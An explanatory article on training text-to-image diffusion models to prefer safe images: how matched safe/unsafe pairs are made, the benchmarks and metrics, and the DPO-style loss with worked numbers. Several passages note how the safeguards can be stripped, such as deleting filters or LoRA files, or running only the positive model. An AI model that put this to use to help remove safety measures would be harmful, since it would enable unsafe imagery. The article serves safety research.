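# Safe images as the preferred outputs in preference training of image generators

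## What does it mean to train an image generator to prefer a safe picture?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers can make such a model safer by training it on pairs of similar pictures, one unsafe and one harmless, until it tends to produce a harmless picture even when prompted for an unsafe one. "Unsafe" covers nudity and gore, and in most of this work also hate, harassment, self-harm and illegal activity. If a user asks for a man standing in a city street, covered in blood, the trained model draws much the same man and street as the original model would, but leaves out the blood. The user sees no error message. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows samples of this kind, including one in which a man keeps his pose while the shocking content around him disappears.

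For each prompt, an image generator defines a probability distribution over possible pictures. Training it to prefer one picture to another means raising the probability of the first relative to the second, which does not imply that the model has wishes.

### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Nearly all the models at issue are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, add a known amount of random noise to it, and have a neural network estimate the noise. They adjust the network's weights (the numbers that define it) to reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous collection of pictures and at every strength of noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, until a clean picture remains after some fifty rounds. Early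 rounds settle the layout, and later ones fill in the detail. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments, does all this in a compressed representation and converts the result to pixels at the end.

The prompt acts at every round. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, and the network makes two noise estimates, one with those numbers and one without. The program then exaggerates the difference:

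estimate used = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The constant s is the guidance scale, usually between 0 and 20, and a larger value makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

What the network can draw depends on its training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion English image-text pairs scraped from the web, and its makers kept pictures that the dataset's compilers had marked as potentially inappropriate. One result is that the model can produce unsafe pictures from safe requests. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted it with a nationality and the word "body" for fifty countries. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, rising to over 75% for "japanese body".

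A preference pair consists of two pictures for one prompt and a label that marks the better one. When developers train for general quality, people compare the two pictures and choose the label. When they train for safety, a rule always labels the safe picture as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. The two should be a matched pair, similar in everything except the unsafe content. Developers get the safe picture either by generating a new one from a cleaned-up prompt or by editing the unsafe one. This kind of label is odd, because for the prompt about the bloody street, the rejected image matches the prompt and the preferred image only partly follows it.

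In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) present a method called DUO and explain why the safe partner matters. If training only pushes the model away from a picture of a naked woman in a forest, nothing indicates what is wrong with the picture, so the model may lose the ability to draw women and forests along with nudity. Adding a second picture with the same forest and a clothed woman removes most of the ambiguity, because little differs except the clothing.

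### Filters, guidance and concept erasure

Commercial services mostly rely on filters. A prompt filter uses a list of banned words or a language model to check the text before the image generator draws anything. Many dangerous prompts look harmless, so the filter can miss them. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts likely to lead to inappropriate pictures and ran an automatic toxicity scorer over the text. It marked 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from the set triggered their image detectors.

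An output filter checks the finished picture instead. Stable Diffusion comes with a "safety checker" that withholds pictures it classifies as unsafe, along with many harmless ones. The larger problem is that the filters are separate programs from the generator, so once a company has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the generator alone. Some deployers seem to do so. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator of the website lexica.art with examples that the standard checker blocks, and obtained the pictures apparently without restriction.

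Developers can also clean the training data, but they must then train the model from scratch. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered theirs strictly for sexual content. On the same 4,703 prompts, the share of flagged pictures in the sexual category fell from 35% for version 1.4 to 29% for version 2.0, while the share over all categories barely changed (39% to 40%), roughly as one would expect from a filter aimed at one kind of harm. Safe Latent Diffusion Instead steers the picture during generation, by adding another noise estimate, conditioned on a list of unsafe words, and pushing the picture away from it. This needs no training, but it is again an extra step that whoever runs the code can leave out.

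Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a named concept. Some versions train the network to make the same noise estimate whether or not the unsafe words are present. Others use a single equation to rewrite the layers through which the prompt acts. Park and colleagues object that most of these methods depend on specific words. A developer who erases "nudity" may leave "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" intact, and nobody can list in advance every phrase that leads to the same picture. Liu and colleagues say that existing methods also damage the model when used to erase more than about a hundred concepts, whereas they trained on 723.

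Preference training on matched pairs is related to concept erasure, and Park and colleagues class their own method as "unlearning". Both approaches change the model's weights, so their effect does not depend on a separate program that a user can delete. Preference training differs in using pictures, not only words, to define what should go and what should replace it. But Park's and Liu's groups both train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. If a company ships the LoRA as a separate file, a user can remove it as easily as a filter, so Liu and colleagues recommend merging it into the model before release. The training also does not affect copies of the untrained model that are already in circulation. Park and colleagues advise combining their method with data filtering or safety checkers.

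### From language models to pictures

The technique came from language models, where the preferred answer to an unsafe request is usually a refusal. A text-to-image model can only return a picture, so a refusal would have to be a picture too, perhaps a blank or a warning sign. Liu and colleagues tried both refusal pictures and similar safe pictures, and chose the safe pictures, which they describe as a slight departure from practice with language models. A refusal is obvious to the user, but someone who gets a street without blood may think the model misread the prompt.

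Until 2023, the standard way to train a model on preferences was to fit a separate reward model to human choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, replaced both steps with one loss computed directly on pairs of better and worse outputs. The method (DPO) was for text, but the paper's closing discussion listed generative models in other modalities as a possible use.

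DPO is hard to apply to diffusion models because it needs the probability that the model assigns to an output. A language model can calculate this word by word, but a diffusion model cannot, because countless denoising paths end in the same picture. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues published in November 2023, avoids the problem by comparing errors in predicting noise instead. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on a collection of more than 851,000 human comparisons. The pictures became more visually appealing and matched their prompts better, but the work did not aim to improve safety.

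DUO followed in July 2024. Park and colleagues present it as the first use of preference optimization for unlearning, and they applied it to nudity and violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4. AlignGuard, first called SafetyDPO, appeared in December 2024 and was presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. It covers seven categories of harm. Liu and colleagues train a separate LoRA, which they call a safety expert, for each category and then merge the seven into one.

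### What the measurements count

Claims about these methods rest on a few sets of prompts and a few automatic scores. Schramowski and colleagues built I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts. They searched lexica.art, which stores prompts that real users typed into Stable Diffusion, using 26 keywords such as "bullying" and "vandalism", and sorted the results into seven categories. The prompts are therefore realistic, but they reflect the users of one model in 2022. Unsafe Diffusion is a smaller set of 932 human-designed prompts in five categories. For harmless requests, researchers use COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

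The most common safety score is the inappropriate probability (IP), the share of generated pictures that automatic detectors flag as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues, who introduced IP alongside I2P, count a picture if either of two detectors flags it. The first, Q16, is a general classifier trained on images that people in the United States had scored from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"), with any image averaging below 2.5 treated as inappropriate. Those images included almost no explicit nudity, and Q16 performs poorly on it, so the second detector, NudeNet, covers exposed body parts. In the original protocol, only exposed genitalia counted.

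IP therefore reflects the judgments of one country's raters, and it gives a graze the same weight as a massacre. False positives also keep it above zero even when the images are harmless. Schramowski and colleagues estimate the combined detectors' false-positive rate at roughly 0.09, though they seem to have assumed, without counting, that most of the flags under their strongest setting were mistakes. Liu and colleagues report an IP of 0.06 for COCO, whose captions are harmless. The two figures come from different pictures, and neither is an exact correction for the other. But when a trained model scores below about 0.1 on unsafe prompts, IP alone cannot show how much unsafe content remains.

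DUO and CePU, a later method, define defence success rate differently. In DUO, it is the share of pictures made from attack prompts (prompts built to get around a safeguard) that a detector finds free of the unsafe concept. In CePU, it is the percentage fall in detections compared with the untrained model. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 100 attack pictures before training and 20 of 100 after, with one detection per flagged picture. The rate is 80% by DUO's definition and 50% by CePU's.

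The detectors differ as well. Park and colleagues detect nudity with NudeNet and count exposed female breasts, which makes their test stricter than the one in IP. To detect violence, they ask GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, whether the picture might be offensive, insulting or threatening or might otherwise cause anxiety, so a gloomy picture without any violence could fail. Under one attack, DUO returned completely corrupted images, which count as successful defences because they contain nothing that a detector recognises.

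Other work reports raw counts. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), untrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces 646 NudeNet detections on I2P. Each detection is a body part, and one picture can contain several, so the count cannot be converted into an IP.

The usual score for ordinary image quality is FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated pictures and those of real ones; lower is better. FID comparisons are reliable only within one experiment. Park and colleagues report an FID of 13.52 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Liu and colleagues report 69.77 for the closely related version 1.5. Much of the gap probably comes from sample size, about 30,000 COCO captions in the first case and 3,000 in the second. FID also doesn't measure whether a picture fits its prompt. CLIPScore measures this with CLIP, a network that maps pictures and texts into a common numerical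 space; higher is better.

FID and CLIPScore can both miss plain errors. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, re-tested several safety methods with TIFA, a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions on objects, counts, colours and spatial relations. A second model answers the questions by inspecting the picture. One of the methods, DES, retrains the text encoder and does not use picture pairs. Its FID was slightly better than the original model's (16.23 against 17.23) and its CLIPScore only a little lower (25.5 against 26.5). But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and its score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Yousaf and colleagues propose a rival method, but the gap between the scores does not depend on it.

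LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. Park and colleagues give the original and the trained model the same starting noise and caption, and report one minus LPIPS as a measure of how much of the original behaviour remains. This detects changes to individual pictures that FID misses because it compares whole sets of pictures. However, it cannot distinguish change from damage, because the score also falls when the trained model produces a different but equally good picture of a dog. They compute it, like FID and CLIPScore, on COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs and include few requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe, such as a surgical illustration or a classical nude.

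## How are matching unsafe and safe images made?

Almost no two existing photographs differ only in whether there is blood on someone's shirt, so developers have an image generator produce both images in a matched pair. They either change the prompt and generate a second image, or edit the unsafe one. For an image of a man standing in a city street, covered in blood, they could leave the blood out of the second prompt or edit it out of the image.

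### Rewriting the prompt

For AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues ask a language model for keywords in each category of harm, such as "homicide" or "nude". The model then writes a prompt for a scene that contains the keyword. For the street scene, the keyword might be "blood" and the prompt "a man standing in a city street at dusk, his shirt covered in blood". Next, they ask the model to remove every reference to the keyword and otherwise change the meaning as little as possible. The prompt might become "a man standing in a city street at dusk, wearing a white shirt". The generator they want to make safer then makes an image from each prompt.

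Each entry in the dataset holds the two prompts and the two pictures. Nobody has to compare the pictures, which saves considerable human labelling across hundreds of concepts.

Liu and colleagues' dataset, CoProV2, covers 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. It has 23,690 pairs of prompts, with 15,690 for training (about 22 per concept on average) and 8,000 for testing. Liu and colleagues took the concepts from CoPro, an older collection of 56,526 prompts without pictures, but replaced its prompts because many of them did not lead to unsafe pictures. Detectors flagged only 23% of the pictures generated from CoPro, against 36% for I2P and 47% for Unsafe Diffusion, both of which contain prompts that people wrote. Liu and colleagues attribute the low share to the language model used to create CoPro. When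 they used Mistral-Nemo-Instruct with new instructions, the share rose to 43%.

Liu and colleagues also trained on parts of the dataset to test how many pairs the method needs. They conclude that AlignGuard benefits from more data, but their figures don't show a steady gain. The inappropriate probability (IP) after training was 0.10 with a tenth of the data, 0.16 with a quarter, 0.17 with half and 0.07 with all of it, so the model trained on half the pairs was less safe than the one trained on a tenth. CLIPScore stayed at about 27 for the three smaller sets and rose to 32.3 for the full one. They give one figure per size, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Some difference in how they trained the smaller runs may also explain part of it.

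The main weakness of rewriting is that the generator produces the two images separately. A small change in the words can alter the entire image, so the man in the white shirt may have a different face and stand in a different street. Park and colleagues tried replacing unsafe words with safe ones and found that unrelated features often changed as well. They illustrate the problem with a sample image but do not count how often it occurs. Such a pair no longer shows the model which features to keep. Starting both images from the same random noise would probably make them more alike, but Liu and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they did this.

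Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, also criticize the quality of the images. Shortening "nude woman" to "woman" changes the meaning a great deal, and nothing ensures that the second picture is as attractive as the first or follows the request as well. If the safe pictures are usually worse, training will teach the model to make pictures that are worse as well as safer.

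### Editing the unsafe picture

For DUO, Park and colleagues make the second image of each pair by editing the first with SDEdit, which adds partial noise to an image and then removes it under a new prompt.

The generator first draws the man covered in blood. The program then mixes the picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √α × original picture + √(1 − α) × noise

The number α lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, the picture is almost intact, and when it is close to 0, almost only noise is left. At α = 0.5, the picture and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. The weave of the shirt and the lettering on the shop signs are lost, but broad shapes remain, such as an upright figure in front of a bright street. The generator then removes the noise in the usual rounds, while guidance pushes the picture away from "blood". If the unsafe concept has a natural opposite, Park and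 colleagues also guide the picture towards it, such as "dressed" for "naked". For the street scene, "clean shirt" might work.

SDEdit preserves the layout because it skips the early rounds, in which a diffusion model sets the layout. Adding too little noise leaves the red patch on the shirt, but adding too much removes the man and the street as well. A nude figure probably needs more noise than a small wound, since nudity affects the colours and outlines of a large part of the picture.

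SDEdit also takes slightly less computation than drawing twice. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make the pairs for their method, CePU, in the same way. They define the edit strength as the fraction of the denoising rounds that the program repeats. If a full drawing takes 50 rounds and the strength is 0.5, a pair takes 50 + 25 = 75 rounds, whereas two separate drawings take 100. Patel and colleagues see another advantage in having the model make both pictures, because the pictures then resemble what it already produces.

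SDEdit needs a concept that a short phrase can describe, because the guidance has to push away from something specific. "Naked" is specific enough, but "violence" is too broad. Park and colleagues found violence hard to remove with a single LoRA, so they split it into "blood", "suffering", "gun" and "horror", trained on each separately, and merged the results. Kinds of violence that those four words don't cover have no pairs of their own.

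Ruan and colleagues combine editing with a fully rewritten prompt. Their matched pairs are in LibraAlign-HF ("high fidelity"), a part of their LibraAlign-100K dataset. They first use Stable Diffusion XL to generate a picture from a harmful prompt. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, writes a safe prompt that is close in meaning to the harmful one. Stable Diffusion XL then starts from the unsafe picture, rather than from pure noise, and redraws it under the safe prompt. In the street scene, the generator would receive the picture of the bloodstained man along with the full sentence about the man in the white shirt. Starting from the unsafe picture is meant to keep the background, composition and artistic style.

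Ruan and colleagues call this "safety-aware inpainting". Inpainting normally means repainting only a marked region, but this process has no marked region and is much closer to SDEdit. Unlike in DUO, a complete prompt describes the desired picture, so the method does not depend on finding one word to push away from. However, Stable Diffusion XL generated the harmful-safe pairs, while most of the experiments train the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rejected images are not ones the trained model would have generated, so the pairs lack the advantage that Patel and colleagues see in self-generated pairs.

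The process produced 8,265 harmful-safe pairs. Ruan and colleagues added 2,495 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated pictures. In each added pair, both pictures are safe but differ in visual quality. These pairs are meant to keep the model from getting worse at ordinary requests while it learns to avoid unsafe ones.

### A score for how unsafe a picture is

In DUO and AlignGuard, a picture counts as safe or unsafe according to how the developers made it. Ruan and colleagues instead give every picture two scores, one for quality and one for harm. The quality score comes from PickScore, an existing model that predicts which picture people would choose for a given prompt. The harm score comes from a "safety cost model" that they trained themselves.

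This took a much larger and rougher set of about 90,000 pairs, which Ruan and colleagues call LibraAlign-Coarse. They gathered harmful prompts for 634 concepts in seven categories, partly from I2P and partly from DiffusionDB, another collection of prompts that people typed into an image generator. They ran the prompts through several generators with different random seeds, then paired each harmful picture with another harmful picture or with a randomly selected safe one, so these pairs need not match in content. They showed GPT-4o each pair and a four-level severity scale, and asked which picture was more harmful. GPT-4o had to choose even if both were at the same level. They also labeled every picture +1 if it was harmful and −1 if it was safe.

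The cost model takes the part of CLIP that turns pictures into numbers, adds a light extra layer, and produces a single number C for each picture. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − η × [log σ(S₁C₁) + log σ(S₂C₂)]

C₁ is the cost of the picture that GPT-4o judged more harmful, and C₂ is the cost of the other one. S₁ and S₂ are their marks, and η is a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The term before η is small when the model ranks the pictures in the same order as GPT-4o. If C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 0.5, it comes to 0.20, and if the model has them the wrong way round, it comes to 1.70. The part in brackets fixes the zero point, so that harmful pictures get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. (Ruan and colleagues print a plus sign before η, which would do the reverse of what they describe, so it is probably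 a misprint.)

With this loss alone, the costs of safe pictures varied too much. A photograph of a dog could be scored as considerably riskier than one of a cat, and later training might then steer the generator away from dogs for no reason. Ruan and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the cost of safe pictures towards the average for a large pool of verified safe pictures.

Unlike IP, this score can distinguish a minor injury from a massacre. But the model learned its scale from GPT-4o, and the main text gives no figure for how often either agrees with human judges. Ruan and colleagues also use the cost model to grade the generators they trained with it, which favours their own method. On the full I2P set, their trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a better average safety cost than AlignGuard (−7.73 against −6.14), but the usual detectors flag more of its pictures (17.07% against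 13.18%). They infer that the remaining unsafe content is milder. That could be true, but the generator may also have learned to score well on this particular cost model.

### Pairs for training in two directions

Wu, Zhu and Zhang (2026) return to rewritten prompts in *SafetyBPO* but give the language model more detailed instructions. BPO stands for bidirectional preference optimization. According to the paper's supplement, the language model first lists places, visible properties, and actions or relations between people that typically accompany a concept. For "blood", these might be an alley, a torn shirt and a fight. The model then uses the list to write a prompt describing a coherent scene, which must include the exact concept word.

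To make the safe half, the language model rewrites the prompt at about the same length and level of detail, keeping the objects and setting where it can present them harmlessly. It writes four versions and selects the best one for safety, wholesomeness and relevance. Wu and colleagues also have it vary each pair, for instance by adding an object or changing the pose or background, so that the generator does not learn to react to particular phrasings.

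These instructions ask for a "completely positive, wholesome description", which goes beyond removing a concept and might also change the mood of a scene. Some of the rewritten prompts in the supplement do change the mood. A screaming woman becomes a woman with "an expressive face", and a crowd attacking the police becomes a crowd "in a dynamic interaction" with them. In another prompt, a topless man becomes a man in a casual outfit. Such pairs would train a generator to avoid screams and bare chests, which are often harmless.

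The training objective works in two directions. In the positive direction, the generator learns to prefer the safe picture to the unsafe one, as in DUO and AlignGuard. In the negative direction, training uses both pictures and prompts to capture what the generator should avoid. The code that Wu and colleagues published loads two trained models to generate a picture, one positive and one negative, and builds on an earlier method called Diffusion-NPO. That method, in the account given in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, trains a separate negative model with the preference labels reversed. The negative model becomes good at producing what nobody wants, and the program can then steer away from it. Most likely its noise estimate takes the place of the estimate without a prompt:

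estimate used = negative model's estimate + s × (positive model's estimate − negative model's estimate)

For the street scene, the negative model would favour the bloodstained shirt, and each round would move the picture away from it.

Wu and colleagues tested several combinations of the components. On I2P, the untrained model had an IP of 0.38. Positive training on picture pairs reduced it to 0.26, adding one of the two negative components reduced it to 0.21 or 0.17, and adding both reduced it to 0.11. On four sets of attack prompts, the IP fell from 0.49–0.71 to 0.036–0.16. The lowest score, 0.036, is below the 0.06 for harmless COCO captions, so it may be little more than false positives. The lowest I2P score, 0.11, equals the one Liu and colleagues report for AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the untrained models' scores differed slightly (0.38 and 0.36).

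Another version in the comparison learned its positive preference from prompts instead of pictures. It lowered the IP on I2P only to 0.34 and distorted the images. Wu and colleagues explain that prompts alone don't guide the model in replacing the unsafe content. This result supports using safe pictures, though it comes from a single experiment.

In the supplement, Wu and colleagues judge image quality from selected samples. They found that training in the positive direction alone sometimes produced unnatural poses, distorted shapes or oversimplified scenes. Adding the negative component for images removed unsafe content more consistently but could also remove too much detail. Backgrounds improved when they added the negative component for prompts instead, but more unsafe content could remain. They judge the combination of all three to be the best.

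Running two models takes more memory and computation than running one. It also makes the safeguard easier to weaken, because anyone who has both models can presumably run the positive one alone. Judging by the I2P test, doing so would remove more than half of the improvement, since positive training accounts for 0.12 of the total fall of 0.27.

### How close do the two pictures have to be?

The argument for close pairs is that training responds to whatever distinguishes the safe pictures from the unsafe ones. Random differences matter less than consistent ones. If the man in the street loses his hat in one pair and gains one in another, such changes should largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. But if the safe man smiles every time, or if editing leaves every safe picture slightly blurred, the generator learns to draw smiles or blur. On this reasoning, a rewriting instruction that always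 brightens the mood is more dangerous than one that lets the street change at random.

Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on separately drawn images, yet in their samples the trained model often keeps the pose and layout of the original. They attribute this to the pairs. The samples in a paper are selected, but these show that pairs made by SDEdit are not necessary for keeping the layout.

Patel and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the edit strength of SDEdit, which determines how far the safe picture can depart from the unsafe one. Changing the strength made only a marginal difference to LPIPS and to the number of body parts that NudeNet detected on I2P after training. As the strength approaches 1, SDEdit starts from almost pure noise and comes close to redrawing the picture from the safe prompt, so the result is mild evidence against the view that pairs must be extremely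 close. But the test covered only nudity and only CePU, whose loss has an extra term to keep the model's behaviour on safe prompts unchanged. That term may compensate for poor pairs, and a method without it could be more sensitive to them.

No published experiment seems to change only how the pairs are made, for example by training the same model with the same loss, once on pairs from rewritten prompts and once on pairs from edited pictures. Ruan and colleagues compare their method with AlignGuard, but the two differ in the pictures, the labels and the loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the editing. Patel and colleagues train all the preference methods in their comparison on the same SDEdit pairs, which makes the comparison of losses fair but doesn't test other kinds of pairs.

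Some unsafe images may have no closely matching safe version. A developer can remove blood from a street, but it is less obvious what to remove from a picture of harassment. Liu and colleagues point out that a kitchen with knives is safe, while a scene of someone harassing another person with a knife is not. The harm lies in how the people relate to each other, so a safe version has to change their postures and faces, and perhaps the whole event. Removing an entire object raises a similar problem. Patel and colleagues found no natural counterpart for a picture of an object such as a church, and left the preferred image out of the loss for that task.

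### Errors in the pairs

All these labels depend on the assumption that the generator drew what the prompt described, which is often wrong. In CoProV2, the detectors flagged 43% of the images from unsafe prompts. On the test prompts alone, they flagged 51% of the images from untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, ranging from 44% for illegal activity to 59% for self-harm. If the training prompts give similar results, the detectors would not flag roughly 7,700 to 8,900 of the 15,690 rejected images.

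Some of those pictures are probably unsafe in ways that the detectors miss, since hatred or fraud can be hard to recognise in a picture. In others, the generator will have ignored the crucial word and drawn a man in a clean shirt. Both pictures in the pair are then harmless, and training discourages one of them for no good reason. Liu and colleagues don't mention any check of the pictures before training in their main text. The trained model's IP on the test prompts is still only 0.07, so such errors evidently don't prevent the method from suppressing unsafe content. But they could teach the generator to avoid harmless things that appear in the rejected images.

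An error in the preferred image is potentially worse, because training then makes unsafe content more likely. Such errors can easily happen when the generator makes both images. Schramowski and colleagues obtained explicit nudity from prompts that contained only a nationality and the word "body", so removing "naked" from a prompt does not guarantee clothes. These errors would be most common for subjects that the generator already sexualises. Liu and colleagues report no IP for the images from their safe prompts. In SafetyBPO, the language model selects the best of four rewrites from their text, before any image is generated. SDEdit offers some protection because the guidance pushes away from the unsafe concept, but a weak edit can leave part of that concept in the image.

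Ruan and colleagues' scores could reveal both kinds of error, since their cost model scores the finished picture, but they also allow a new error, in which the harmful picture is preferred. Their training method, T2I-SPO, subtracts 0.15 times the safety cost from each picture's quality score and prefers the picture with the higher result. Suppose the bloodstained man has a cost of 4 and the clean one a cost of −6. The difference of 10 is worth 1.5 points of quality, so the bloodstained picture becomes the preferred image if its quality score is more than 1.5 points higher. The methods' average quality scores on I2P all lie between 18.8 and 19.6, so a gap of that size would be large, but single pictures vary more than averages do. Ruan and colleagues do not report in the main text how many of the 8,265 harmful-safe pairs ended up with the harmful picture preferred.

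## How does the training loss use a pair?

Training adjusts the model's weights to make a number, called the loss, as small as possible. The loss for a matched pair compares the model in training with the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. It falls when the safe picture has gained probability relative to the unsafe one since training began. The formula comes from DPO, and Park and colleagues derive it in full for DUO.

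### From a preference to a reward

The derivation starts from a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each picture x has a reward r(x), a number for how good it is. The probability that a judge prefers picture A to picture B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the same function that appears in Ruan and colleagues' cost model. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability of picking A is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

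To learn rewards from recorded choices, developers minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs (log is the natural logarithm):

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The Bradley-Terry model suits judges who sometimes disagree. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's in the best fit, and a larger gap fits the data worse. In safety pairs, a rule always labels the safe picture as preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap fits best.

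### Staying close to the original model

A model trained only to maximise reward could end up drawing the same high-reward picture every time. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the pictures the trained model generates for a given prompt. Here p(x) is the probability of picture x under the trained model, and p_ref(x) is its probability under the reference model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

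This objective has an exact solution:

p(x) = p_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the picture of the man in a clean shirt has a reward 2 points higher than the picture of the same man covered in blood. With β = 1, the best model multiplies the odds of the clean picture against the bloodstained one by e², or about 7.4. With β = 4, it multiplies them by about 1.65. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

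DPO uses the same equation in reverse, solving it for the reward:

r(x) = β log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z

Read this way, a model's own probabilities imply a reward for every picture. The implied reward is high if the trained model draws the picture more often than the reference model does. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[p(safe)/p_ref(safe)] − β log[p(unsafe)/p_ref(unsafe)])

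The term β log Z cancels because it is the same for both pictures, so developers don't need to compute Z or train a separate reward model. But Z depends on the prompt, so developers must attach both pictures to the same prompt for it to cancel, even if they made the pictures from different prompts.

The penalty is weaker in safety training than the derivation implies. If the safe picture is always preferred, the ideal reward gap is infinite, and dividing it by a larger β still gives infinity. In practice, β affects how quickly the model moves away from its starting point, and the developers decide when to stop training. Liu and colleagues train each of AlignGuard's safety experts for 2,000 steps.

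### From probabilities to noise errors

Diffusion-DPO gets from probabilities, which nobody can calculate for a diffusion model, to noise errors in four moves.

It first replaces the picture with a whole path, meaning the clean picture and all its noisier versions back to pure noise. The derivation above also works for paths. A path's probability is easier to handle than a picture's because it is the product of the probabilities of the path's individual rounds.

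The resulting loss has an average over paths inside the function −log σ, so computing it would require many paths for every pair. Because this function curves upwards, moving the average outside gives a result at least as large (Jensen's inequality). Training then reduces an upper bound on the original loss.

The paths the trained model would have taken to a particular picture are still hard to sample, so Diffusion-DPO instead uses the paths produced by adding noise to the picture. This approximation does not preserve the bound exactly.

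Finally, the log probability ratio for each round becomes a difference between two squared errors in predicting noise. This difference is multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level, though developers usually treat the weight as a constant. A low error takes the place of a high probability because it means that the network can recover that picture from a noisy version of it.

In a training step, the program picks a random noise level and adds noise to both pictures. The trained model and the reference model each estimate the noise in both, which makes four estimates. If E is the squared error of an estimate, the loss is:

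d_safe = E(trained, safe) − E(reference, safe)

d_unsafe = E(trained, unsafe) − E(reference, unsafe)

loss = −log σ(−β × (d_safe − d_unsafe))

These signs follow Liu and colleagues' version. The minus sign before β is there because a lower error means a higher probability. Park and colleagues print a plus sign before the reference model's error on the unsafe picture, which must be a misprint, since their explanation below the formula has a minus. With a plus sign, the loss would be practically zero from the start, leaving almost nothing to learn. For example, if both models had an error of 0.1 on the unsafe picture and β were 500, the number inside σ would start at 100 instead of 0.

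### A worked example

The table gives the loss at the start of training and after three possible changes, with β = 500, one of two values that Park and colleagues recommend for removing nudity. Each error is an average over all the numbers that make up the picture, on a scale where an estimate of "no noise at all" has an error of about 1.

| Outcome | d_safe | d_unsafe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
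| Safe error falls, unsafe error rises | −0.002 | +0.003 | 0.079 |
| Both errors rise | +0.002 | +0.007 | 0.079 |
| Both errors fall | −0.007 | −0.002 | 0.079 |

At the start, the two models are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = log 2, or 0.693. Suppose the error on the safe picture then falls by 0.002 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.003. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −0.002 − 0.003 = −0.005, and multiplying by −500 gives 2.5. Since σ(2.5) = 0.924, the loss is −log 0.924 = 0.079. In Bradley-Terry terms, the model's implied preference for the safe picture has risen from 50% to 92%.

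The other two outcomes give the same loss, because the gap between the differences is still 0.005. In one, the trained model handles the safe picture worse than the original did, and in the other it handles the unsafe picture better.

The example also shows that training pushes the two errors apart less strongly as the gap between them grows. The strength of this push is β × σ(β × (d_safe − d_unsafe)), which is 250 at the start and about 38 once the gap reaches 0.005. It continues to shrink but never reaches zero.

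β keeps the model close to the reference through this fading. To bring the loss down to 0.079, the gap must reach 0.025 with β = 100, but only 0.00125 with β = 2,000. With a large β, most of the training push therefore fades after a small change. As β approaches zero, the fading disappears, and training lowers one error and raises the other at a constant strength.

But β also multiplies the initial push. To compensate, Park and colleagues divide the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by the same factor whenever they increase β. They use 3 × 10⁻⁴ for β = 100, which implies 6 × 10⁻⁵ for β = 500. Their optimiser, Adam, already rescales gradients according to their recent size, so this correction may be too large. Their models with a large β may stay close to the original partly because the training steps are smaller.

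Values of β are hard to compare between papers because the formula varies. Some versions halve the errors, some fold the number of denoising rounds into β, and some sum the error over the picture instead of averaging it, which makes it much larger. Liu and colleagues do not list β among their training settings.

### When both errors grow

Both errors can rise in practice. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO and tracked the two errors separately. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. Over long training runs, the pictures became oversaturated and their textures broke down.

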